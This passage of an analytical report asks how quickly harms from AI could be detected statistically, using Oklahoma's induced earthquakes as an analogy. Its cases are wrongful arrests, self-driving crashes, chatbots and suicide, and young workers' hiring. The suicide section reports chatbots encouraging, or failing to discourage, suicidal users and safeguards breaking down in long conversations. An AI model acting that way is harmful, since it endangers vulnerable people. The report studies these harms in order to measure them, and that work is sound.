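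Wrongful arrests are unusual because a single case can be easier to trace than the overall trend, whereas in Oklahoma the overall rise in earthquakes was easier to trace than a single earthquake. If a police file shows that officers relied on a face match and the arrested person was elsewhere, a court can connect the error to one system. Yet nobody knows whether such arrests are becoming more common. Mengesha and colleagues cite an American Civil Liberties Union list of documented cases, which has two each for 2022, 2023 and 2024. In their own search of the AI Incident Database, they found six people harmed in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024.

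### What it means when reports double

A count of reported incidents combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms recorded

The amount of use is a measure of exposure. The next table shows a hypothetical chatbot with 40 recorded incidents in its first year and 80 in its second. Three different scenarios for the second year could produce this doubling.

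| | Year 1 | Year 2, safer but busier | Year 2, more harmful | Year 2, more reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 200 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Harms per million conversations | 10 | 8 | 20 | 10 |
| Total harms | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Share recorded | 4% | 5% | 4% | 8% |
| Recorded incidents | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

In the "safer but busier" case, each conversation is 20% less likely to cause harm, but 600 more people are harmed because use has doubled. In the last case, only people's willingness to report has changed, perhaps after a well-publicised lawsuit. Someone who saw only the 40 and the 80 could not tell these cases apart.

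US rules require certain companies to report self-driving car crashes that meet set criteria, so changes in willingness to report have less effect on the counts. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 such reports in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports therefore nearly doubled, while the rate fell from around 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

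The 2025 mileage is the weakest figure because it is scaled up from the published miles of one company, Waymo, using the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. If the share was 68%, the industry drove only about 137 million miles that year, and the rate was about 7.5 per million miles. The rate would still have fallen, but by only about half as much as it does with the average share.

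### Four trajectories and the option to abstain

Mengesha and colleagues use the two trends, in use and in harm per use, to sort a harm into one of four trajectories.

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

The causes of an escalating harm need urgent investigation. A concentrating harm affects fewer people but more severely, so protection should focus on those still exposed. The label "mitigating" can be falsely reassuring, since it would apply to both the self-driving cars and the safer but busier chatbot even though their total harm rose.

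The fifth possible result is "unclassifiable". Analysts should abstain if the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, or if experts cannot agree on a range. For less extreme uncertainty, the method calculates

change in harm per use = ln(harms in year 2 ÷ harms in year 1) − ln(use in year 2 ÷ use in year 1)

A negative result means that harm per use has fallen. The analyst gives a range of possible error for each estimate, and a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. The method gives less weight to the four trajectories when the direction of a trend varies between draws. For the self-driving cars, it put 91% of the weight on "mitigating".

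Suppose an analyst knows the invented chatbot's number of conversations exactly, but each year's total of harms could be twice or half the estimate. The 20% improvement is then too small to stand out from the uncertainty, and about 66% of the weight falls on "unclassifiable". Three of the five real questions that Mengesha and colleagues worked through also came out as "unclassifiable": wrongful arrests, AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms, and investment scams. Their study of self-harm and chatbots came out as "mitigating", with much less confidence than for the cars.

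Abstaining is better than reporting a trend that the data cannot support, and it shows which figures are missing. But even a confident classification would not establish a cause, because the method tests only whether harms that someone has already linked to AI are becoming more frequent per use. Oklahoma's officials spent most of their time on the earlier question of whether injection was responsible.

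### Why AI harms could be faster to trace than earthquakes

AI companies can have much better records of exposure than the monthly injection volumes that Oklahoma's regulator collected. A chatbot company can log the time and content of each message, the model version and the account that used it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses such logs to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025, with a method meant to protect users' privacy. It found severe potential to distort a user's view of reality in roughly one in 1,300 conversations, a rate so low that a small sample could easily miss such cases. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. Software development made up about 40% of use and carried little of this risk, so a simple count of conversations would be a poor measure of exposure.

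Companies can also run randomised comparisons. If a company gives a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users, the two halves should be alike on average in age, loneliness and everything else that might confound the result. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the safeguard. Scientists at Rangely had similar control over the suspected cause when they raised and lowered the pressure in the oil field, but Oklahoma's researchers could only compare areas and years.

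Both advantages are limited because a company sees what people type, and much of the harm happens elsewhere. A conversation log may show that a user was in distress without showing whether that person later went to hospital or lost a job. *Who's in Charge?* mostly measures the potential for harm, and its estimates of actual harm are probably too low. A randomised comparison between two versions of a chatbot also cannot show the effect of having no chatbot. Denying some users access might not show this either, because they could turn to a competitor.

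### Why they could be slower

Outside researchers usually cannot see the logs unless the company invites them in, as OpenAI did with METR. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies have a reason not to write harms down, because someone suing them could obtain the records. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, also thinks governments will find it politically easier to collect data on security incidents than on other harms. If so, break-ins, which are already the easiest AI harm to trace, will also have the best public records.

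Access to logs also doesn't guarantee that a company will notice a problem. Yan and others (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Sidhu and colleagues think companies may be unable to detect some diffuse harms unless the people affected report them.

When the suspected cause is an AI model, it also keeps changing. Companies replace their models every few months, whereas water from a disposal well stays in the rock for decades. In the self-harm study, Mengesha and colleagues had to use three different estimates, within a single year, of how well ChatGPT responded. A researcher who needs two years of data may therefore end up with an average over several models, none of which is still in use. Someone investigating an older case may be unable to test the version that the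 person was talking to. The water's effect on a fault also follows an equation that scientists had tested before 2009, but no such equation predicts how much a given number of conversations will affect someone's mood or skills.

The comparisons that worked in Oklahoma relied on some areas having more exposure to injection than others. But a company can release a chatbot to most of the world on the same day. If a harm then rises everywhere, researchers have no equivalent of the quiet areas around Enid and Oklahoma City, and anything else that changed at about the same time is a possible confounder.

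Some people have not yet been exposed to particular uses of AI, so researchers can still compare them with people who have. A December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite found that 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024, so about two-thirds had not. But those people were not chosen at random. They may be healthier or have a doctor they trust, and either could make chatbots look more harmful than they are. The group also shrinks as more people use chatbots, so researchers who wait for better data may have fewer people left to compare.

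## How long would it take to detect a rise in suicide caused by chatbots?

If chatbots raised the number of suicides in the United States by 1%, about 490 more people would die each year, but it might take 40 years to detect the increase in the national count. The count changes by more than 1% in most years, and did so long before chatbots existed. So far, most of the evidence about chatbots and suicide comes from company figures, lawsuits and small surveys.

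### What OpenAI's figure means

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. By that December ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues cite, so 0.15% would be nearly 1.3 million people a week worldwide.

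Such a large number doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, because any large group of people includes many who are suicidal. Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues report in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* that an estimated 2.9 million people in the United States aged 12 or older attempted suicide in 2024. If a random tenth of that age group had used a chatbot that had no effect on anyone, about 290,000 of its users would still have attempted suicide that year. Real users are also not a random sample, because some people turn to a chatbot when they are already in distress. This raises the share of distressed users even if the chatbot makes nobody worse.

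The estimate also includes false alarms. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are planning suicide. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the others would produce about 900 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones. OpenAI acknowledges this problem but doesn't give its false alarm rate.

Chatbots may also prevent deaths. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people to crisis lines, and someone who has told nobody else may tell a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people who used chatbots for emotional support, found that about half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. About 15% of all respondents had received no professional care in that time. A prevented death leaves no record, so only the harmful cases reach the courts and the news. If chatbots caused 600 deaths a year and prevented 500, the national count would rise by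 only 100, even though better safeguards might have prevented many of the 600.

### The lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The complaints allege, among other harms, that ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it. The states are suing under consumer protection laws, largely over what OpenAI told the public, so they may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

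OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for children and that it would keep improving them. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the company also said teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average could hide the users most at risk. If 99 teenagers spent ten minutes a day on it and one spent five hours, their average would be about 13 minutes. Mengesha and colleagues note that the deaths in the news often followed thousands of messages, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that safeguards can break down in long conversations.

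One San Francisco judge is also handling 33 lawsuits against OpenAI together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most claim product liability, negligence or wrongful death. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would protect it from product liability law. If the court agrees, it could reject the product liability claims without deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, agreed in January 2026 to settle similar suits involving teenagers, which also leaves the cause undecided.

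These cases concern specific attribution. The plaintiffs may have a full record of what the chatbot wrote, but they still have to argue that the person would otherwise have lived. Even if every plaintiff won, the verdicts would not show how much chatbots had raised the suicide rate, because nobody would know how many people had similar conversations and came to no harm. Some of the deaths would not appear in US statistics. One plaintiff is a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

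### Reports, surveys and tests

Researchers have also collected accounts from outside the courts. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of mental health problems linked to chatbots. Eleven of the reports mention suicidal thoughts, four mention a death by suicide, and about a third describe previous mental illness. Reporting was voluntary, and people who never suspected a chatbot had no reason to submit a report. Like the first case reports about a drug, these accounts can justify further study but can't show how common the harm is.

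*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* goes further by comparing users with one another. Its researchers asked users whether a chatbot had encouraged a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. They then looked for links with users' outcomes, adjusting for distress, suicidal thoughts and other factors. Adjusting for distress makes sense because distressed people may have different conversations. But if a chatbot made someone more distressed, the adjustment hides part of its effect, just as comparing only injection sites with similar early earthquakes would hide part of the effect of injection. Because the researchers asked about everything in one survey, it is also hard to tell whether the distress came before or after the chatbot's responses.

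Other research tests the chatbots themselves. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), for example, examines how they reply when a suicidal user declines a suggestion to seek help. Tests like this can identify dangerous replies but can't measure how many people they harm.

### The national count

*Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. If the annual count varied only by chance, its standard deviation would be about 220 deaths, or 0.45%. A 1% rise would then take 1.8 years to detect, according to the formula used above for earthquakes.

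But the count also changes for other reasons. *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023* (Garnett and Zehner, 2025) gives annual totals from 2003 onwards. Suicides rose from 31,484 in 2003 to 48,344 in 2018, fell by 3.2% in 2020 and rose by 4.8% in 2021. With the two latest years added, the yearly percentage changes have a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.

Averaging over T years reduces the standard deviation by a factor of √T if the years vary independently. For the same 5% false-alarm rate and 90% chance of detection as before, the wait is

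T = (2.93 × standard deviation ÷ size of the rise)²

For a 1% rise, this is (2.93 × 2.18)², or about 41 years. The answer depends on how an analyst measures the drift.

| Source of year-to-year variation | Standard deviation | Wait for a 1% rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0.45% | 1.8 years |
| Independent deviations from a steady trend | 1.5% | 20 years |
| Yearly changes, 2003–2025 | 2.2% | 41 years |
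| Counts around their average, 2018–2025 | 2.3% | 47 years |

The 20-year figure assumes that each year's deviation disappears the next year. A yearly change then contains two deviations, one from each year, so the standard deviation of a single year's deviation is 2.2% divided by √2. The assumption is probably too optimistic, because suicides rose every year from 2003 to 2018. At the other extreme, every change might carry over permanently into later years. Waiting longer would then not help, and a sudden rise would have to be about 6.4%, or 3,100 deaths, to stand out in the year it happened.

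Large effects are much easier to detect. With a standard deviation of 2.2%, a 5% rise, or about 2,400 more deaths a year, would take less than two years to detect, plus the wait for final figures, which usually come out 11 months after the end of the year.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly chatbot users in the United States grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Suicides fell by 35 from 2024 to 2025. That is some evidence against chatbots having caused a net increase of 10%, but hardly any against an increase of 1%.

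Other changes may also have hidden a larger increase. KFF's *Suicide Deaths*, an analysis by a US health policy organisation, suggests that the national 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and distance from the pandemic may have contributed to the small decline since 2022. If these changes had cut suicides by 3% while chatbots raised them by 3%, the total would have stayed the same.

A rise can be easier to detect in a smaller group. In 2023, 6,417 people aged 10 to 24 died by suicide. If all 490 extra deaths were in this group, its count would rise by 7.6%, and with a standard deviation of 2.2% the increase would probably show within a year. But the lawsuits have drawn attention to teenagers, so choosing their age group now is a little like drawing a circle around Prague after the earthquake. Looking only at this group would also miss any deaths among people over 24.

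### Emergency visits give a faster but less direct signal

Health departments usually send the federal government data on emergency visits within 24 hours. In the hospitals that Singichetti and colleagues studied, suspected suicide attempts among people aged 12 to 17 fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose nearly 8%, to 78.9, in 2025.

Most of that increase came from a 5% fall in the denominator, emergency visits of all kinds in this age group. Visits for suspected attempts rose by only 2%, from 3,225 to 3,295 a month. The extra 70 a month is still more than chance alone would usually produce, so it counts as a detection. But it is weak evidence about chatbots' role, because adolescents' visits for suspected attempts fell in 2023 and 2024, when chatbot use was also growing. Singichetti and colleagues point out that suicide attempts have no single cause.

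### Counting conversations instead of deaths

Mengesha and colleagues looked more narrowly at conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They asked in how many of these a chatbot encouraged such thoughts or acts, or failed to discourage them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Harm counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
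| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Both entries for 2024 were individual suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, six were about individuals, three were safety tests, and three were general accounts of the problem. Two of those general accounts, including one based on OpenAI's 0.15% figure, accounted for nearly all of the harm count and its more than tenfold range. A second database, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, had 77 matches for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general accounts, three individual cases remained.

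The researchers therefore estimated the trend from other data. They multiplied the estimated number of weekly US users of all chatbots by OpenAI's 0.15%, then by the share of poor responses that OpenAI had reported for successive models. Harmful conversations grew 1.7-fold while conversations seeking support grew threefold, so the harm per conversation fell by almost half. The method gave 58.6% of the weight to "mitigating", 31.6% to "unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "escalating".

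The direction is plausible if OpenAI's safeguards improved as much as it reported, but the totals are probably too high. The shares of poor responses came from tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, and the company warns that their error rates do not represent ordinary use. The estimates also assume that people and chatbots behave much the same on every platform. A person who has such conversations every week could be counted 52 times in a year.

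None of these numbers is a count of deaths. If one in 10,000 of the 4 million harmful conversations led to a death that would not otherwise have happened, there would be 400 more deaths a year. With the 2.2% standard deviation, it would take about 60 years to detect them in the national count.

### Faster study designs

A cohort study follows people who use chatbots heavily and similar people who don't, then compares what happens to them. Since both groups live through the same years, national drift matters much less. The difficulty is that suicide is rare for any one person. If r₁ and r₂ are the yearly risks in the two groups, the number of people needed in each group for a one-year study is roughly

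n = 8.6 × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₂ − r₁)²

where 8.6 is 2.93 squared.

| Outcome | Yearly risk without heavy use | People per group to detect a doubling | People per group to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 14 per 100,000 | 184,000 | 3.4 million |
| Suicide attempt | 1 per 100 | 2,600 | 47,000 |

Given the risks in the table, which are rough national averages, a cohort study of attempts is realistic, although attempts and deaths don't always move together. The study would need a comparison group, because people often start looking for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a month later anyway. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks without a comparison group. Three of the four researchers also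 had ties to Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

Case-control studies start from deaths that have already happened, so researchers don't have to wait for rare events. Doll and Hill used this design to study lung cancer in 1950. Researchers might compare 500 people who died by suicide with 1,000 living people of the same age, sex and psychiatric history. If 15% of the first group and 10% of the second had used chatbots heavily in the month before, the odds of heavy use would be 1.6 times as high among those who died. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and 500 deaths is only about 1% of the annual US total. But people may use chatbots more because a crisis is already developing. Including some people who survived a suicidal crisis in the comparison group would reduce this problem.

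Both designs work better with chat logs than with memories, partly because families may not know what a relative typed. People could agree in advance to let researchers link their logs to their medical and death records, and relatives could give permission after a death. Researchers could then compare the weeks before a suicide attempt with earlier weeks of the same person's life, much as McClure and colleagues compared each block of Oklahoma with itself. This controls for stable differences between people, such as age or a long-term illness, but a job loss or breakup could still lead to both heavier chatbot use and the attempt. People who consent may also differ from those who refuse.

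A staggered release of a new safeguard would give the clearest evidence of cause. If a chatbot had 100 million US users, a random half could get the safeguard three months before the rest. At the national rate, about 1,750 people in each half would die by suicide in those three months. National trends would affect both halves equally, so the comparison would have a 90% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in deaths. A 1% reduction would take about 24 years to detect, so researchers would do better to focus on users who had already shown signs of suicidal planning, or to measure attempts.

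In internal tests, OpenAI compared responses with and without a later safeguard and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in everyday chats. Measuring suicide attempts or deaths would require links to health records. It would be hard to justify holding back a finished safeguard just for research, but if a company has to release one gradually anyway, choosing at random who gets it first wouldn't delay the release.

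## Has AI reduced the hiring of young workers, and can that be told apart from other causes?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By June 2026, in a large sample of US payroll records, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by about 10% in other occupations. Economists detected this gap in under three years, whereas a 1% rise in suicides might take 40 years to detect. Economists still disagree about what caused the gap. AI use at work spread quickly in these years, as wastewater injection had in Oklahoma, but interest rates, tax rules and working habits were also changing.

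### The payroll study

The figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), uses ADP's records to compare occupations and age groups. The latest revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026.

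They measured exposure using GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could automate each task in a job, then sorted occupations into five groups. Software development is in the most exposed group and cleaning is in the least exposed. The 11% fall is for the two most exposed groups, and the 10% growth is for the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations would have had 110 if they had kept pace with the others. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

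Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, but those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. Base pay hardly changed.

Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks to Claude rather than work on them with it, according to Anthropic's classification of conversations. In the states where people use Claude most, employment for this age group fell by about 19% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It fell least in the states with the lowest use. The comparison between states is only suggestive, because they also differ in their industries.

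### Why other studies find less

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked at the whole workforce. Large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the number of people working in the occupations most at risk. But Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

Both results can be true, because a loss this small would hardly show in the national mix. The exposed occupations employed about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample, so an 11% fall in those occupations removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so the loss was under 0.6% of all jobs in it.

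Unemployment figures can also miss a fall in hiring because a graduate whom no software firm ever hired does not count as an unemployed programmer, and may be working in a shop. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, found fewer workers under 30 in exposed occupations but no rise in unemployment among them. The same pattern may hold across the whole economy. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI is slowing hiring instead of raising unemployment.

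The most recent evidence against a large effect comes from unemployment data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment rate was not unusually high for a summer, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but were not searching did not change the result. This is good evidence against a sudden jump in unemployment in 2026, but weaker evidence against a slow decline in employment, because the comparison years were 2022 to 2025, when most of the payroll gap had already opened.

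The estimated gap also depends on the data source. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their comparison with the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey. The two sources gave similar gaps for professional, information and financial services (23 and 21 points). They differed on education, health and public administration, partly because the bureau had revised the survey's weights. The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so its 19% figure is not a reliable estimate for the whole economy.

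Government records that match workers to their employers give a result closer to the payroll study's. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) compared industries within states and found that, after adjustment, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% over ten quarters.

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) of the investment firm Apollo measured occupations' exposure to AI by how people actually used Claude. They found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth, almost the reverse of the payroll result. They didn't focus on young workers, however, and an occupation's total can hide a loss among beginners.

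An official Danish survey asks firms whether they use AI. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) used the answers to compare each firm's employment with its own earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at firms that first used AI in 2023 had fallen 11% further behind trend than at non-adopters. The whole gap came from reduced hiring at firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. The shortfall was 25% in occupations exposed to AI and 7% in others. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and those that already expect to shrink may be keener to try it. Well operators created the same difficulty when they changed their injection in response to earthquakes. The effect was also too small to show up in national employment.

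Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. Total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms, and fewer contracts are ending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a similar slowdown in junior hiring at exposed British firms, but also cites Danish and US studies that found no effect on overall employment.

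*신입 채용 감소, AI 때문인가 경기 때문인가* (Lee, 2026) reports central bank figures showing that South Korea lost 285,000 youth jobs between June 2022 and June 2026, 94% of them in industries highly exposed to AI. Workers in their fifties gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. The share of young Koreans in work has also fallen, which a shrinking young population alone would not explain.

The results depend more on what researchers measured than on which country they studied. They found little change in total employment almost everywhere, but in several countries they found a fall in entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI.

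### What the comparison assumes

Subtracting the change in one group from the change in another is called difference-in-differences. For the payroll figures, this gives −11 − 10 = −21 percentage points. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as general economic growth, but not the effect of a cause that affects exposed occupations more. The breakdown below is invented to match the changes in the payroll data exactly.

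| | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, November 2022 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| General growth | +12 | +12 | 0 |
| Hiring slump | −17 | −2 | −15 |
| AI | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Young workers, June 2026 | 89 | 110 | −21 |

In this example, AI accounts for 6 points of the 21-point gap between the groups, and the slump accounts for the other 15. An economist who saw only the first and last rows, and assumed that the groups would otherwise have moved together, would blame AI for the whole gap. That would be correct if the slump had instead lowered each group by 2 points and AI had lowered exposed occupations by 21, but the first and last rows would be the same as they are here.

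Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupations only partly separates AI's effect from other causes. If a slump had hurt AI-exposed occupations in general, experienced workers in them should have fallen behind too. But a hiring freeze can reduce employment among young workers alone. A firm that stops recruiting keeps its 45-year-olds, but its 22-to-25 group empties within four years as workers turn 26 and aren't replaced. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Millet, 2026) attributes the payroll pattern mainly to a hiring slowdown of this kind.

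A hiring freeze might also hit exposed occupations hardest because many of them require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked at occupations that do not require a degree and found a similar gap, which differences in starting age are unlikely to explain.

### The other suspects

For a stricter comparison, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used firms with records back to 2018 and adjusted for differences between occupations. The table shows the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed.

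| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Higher interest rates are another possible cause. The US central bank raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and summer 2023, according to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026). The timing fits, because AI models were still weak in 2022. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI falling after the rate rises began but before ChatGPT appeared.

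Yet adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap. The occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from old. Using a different method, Tucker estimated that interest-rate changes might explain up to a quarter of young workers' relative decline through mid-2025. The gap has kept widening even though rates have since come down, a test similar to the fall in oil prices in Oklahoma. Rates probably explain some of the gap, but not most of it.

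A weak job market may still matter more than AI for young people as a whole. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes much of graduates' difficulty to a low hiring rate across the economy. Economists at the St. Louis Fed linked about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, according to Higher Ed Dive. That demand raises the requirements for beginners, which is different from having AI do their work.

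**Over-hiring.** Many technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back. Leaving out technology firms makes the payroll gap only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations barely changes it. The longer record does show a boom and a correction, but the boom peaked earlier, in mid-2020. By then, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen 13 points relative to the least exposed, as office work survived the pandemic better than other work. It then fell 30 points, returning to its old level by about November 2022 and ending 17 points below it.

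A decline that was only a correction should have stopped at the old level. But the most serious weakness in the timing evidence is that the decline began before ChatGPT's release, and nobody can observe where it would have ended without AI.

A tax change may have discouraged US companies from hiring developers. From 2022, they could no longer deduct all their research spending, including software development, in the year they spent it. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink sharply when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, but it does not.

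Offshoring cannot fully explain why employment of young people grew more slowly in occupations more exposed to AI. Jobs that can be done from home are easier to move abroad, but the same pattern appears among occupations that mostly have to be done on site. These include bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, whose work is fairly exposed to AI.

Remote work might also make beginners less worth hiring, because they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and found the opposite. The two analyses differed only in their data, so the dispute remains open.

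**Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and economists disagree about what that means. Pandemic schooling may have left graduates less prepared, in which case the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. Or AI may be best at what colleges teach, so an occupation's share of graduates partly measures its exposure to AI. The adjustment would then hide part of AI's effect, just as adjusting for distress could hide harm from a chatbot. With all three adjustments, the range includes zero.

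Young people in jobs exposed to AI may work for firms that are doing badly. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. They found a 13% relative decline in young workers' employment in exposed jobs in the first version of their study, and 16% in the November 2025 version. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) adds that the decline became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably contributed to the earlier fall.

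The estimate has since become less stable. When the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure ratings but kept their original rules for selecting firms, the decline for the most exposed fifth of occupations was only about 5%, which could be chance. The decline for the second most exposed fifth was about 12% and statistically significant. If AI were the only cause, the decline should have been larger in the most exposed fifth.

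A manager who expects AI to do a junior job soon may leave the post empty, and a graduate then misses out because of AI even though no AI has taken over the job. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat because he thinks that, until December 2025, it could not do the jobs firms were cutting. NTD's *Hiring Outlook for College Graduates Worst in 5 Years, US Employers Say* reports an employer survey in which 61% said they were not replacing junior roles with AI, 14% were discussing it and 25% were unsure.

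If firms are cutting jobs because they expect AI to replace workers, the cuts should appear even at firms that do not use AI. The Danish gap between adopters and non-adopters suggests that actual use matters, though adopters may also have higher expectations of AI. The link with tasks that people hand over to Claude is ambiguous in the same way, because managers would expect AI to replace jobs involving those tasks first. No study yet cleanly separates the effect of using AI from the effect of expecting it to replace workers.

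### The lag so far

The first version of the payroll study, which detected a gap, appeared in August 2025, 2.7 years after ChatGPT's release. As of December 2026, four years after the release, economists have not agreed on a general attribution. Oklahoma was at a similar stage four years after its earthquakes began to increase, when federal scientists had blamed human activity and the state had not. Counting from ChatGPT's release somewhat overstates the economists' delay, because the release marks the start of exposure, not of harm. If the decline due to AI began in 2024, as the within-firm comparison suggests, the lag so far is under three years.

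Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates" in their summary of the latest revision of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. The evidence supports a slightly stronger statement, that AI is a "likely contributing factor" in the reduced hiring of young people in exposed US occupations, the same phrase the two geological surveys used about injection in May 2014. This conclusion is based on payroll and government records that agree, the absence of a similar gap among older workers, and the results from Denmark and France. The evidence doesn't establish how much of the reduction AI caused, which could be a small share, or that any particular graduate missed out on a job because of AI.

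Even if we knew why hiring fell, we would still have to decide whether lower hiring is a harm that a government should regulate. An earthquake that wrecks a house benefits nobody, but a firm that needs fewer beginners may lower its prices or expand elsewhere, and employers are generally free to hire fewer people. A government could help by paying for training or subsidising first jobs without restricting AI, whether AI or interest rates had caused the decline.

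## Would today's AI incident rules give regulators evidence in time?

Makers of the most capable AI models must report serious incidents to the European Union within two to 15 days, and certain severe ones to California within 15 days. These rules could give regulators early notice when an AI agent breaks into a computer system, and perhaps when someone dies after using a chatbot. They would miss a small rise in a harm across the population, because nobody could identify a specific incident to report.

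### Who has to report, and from when

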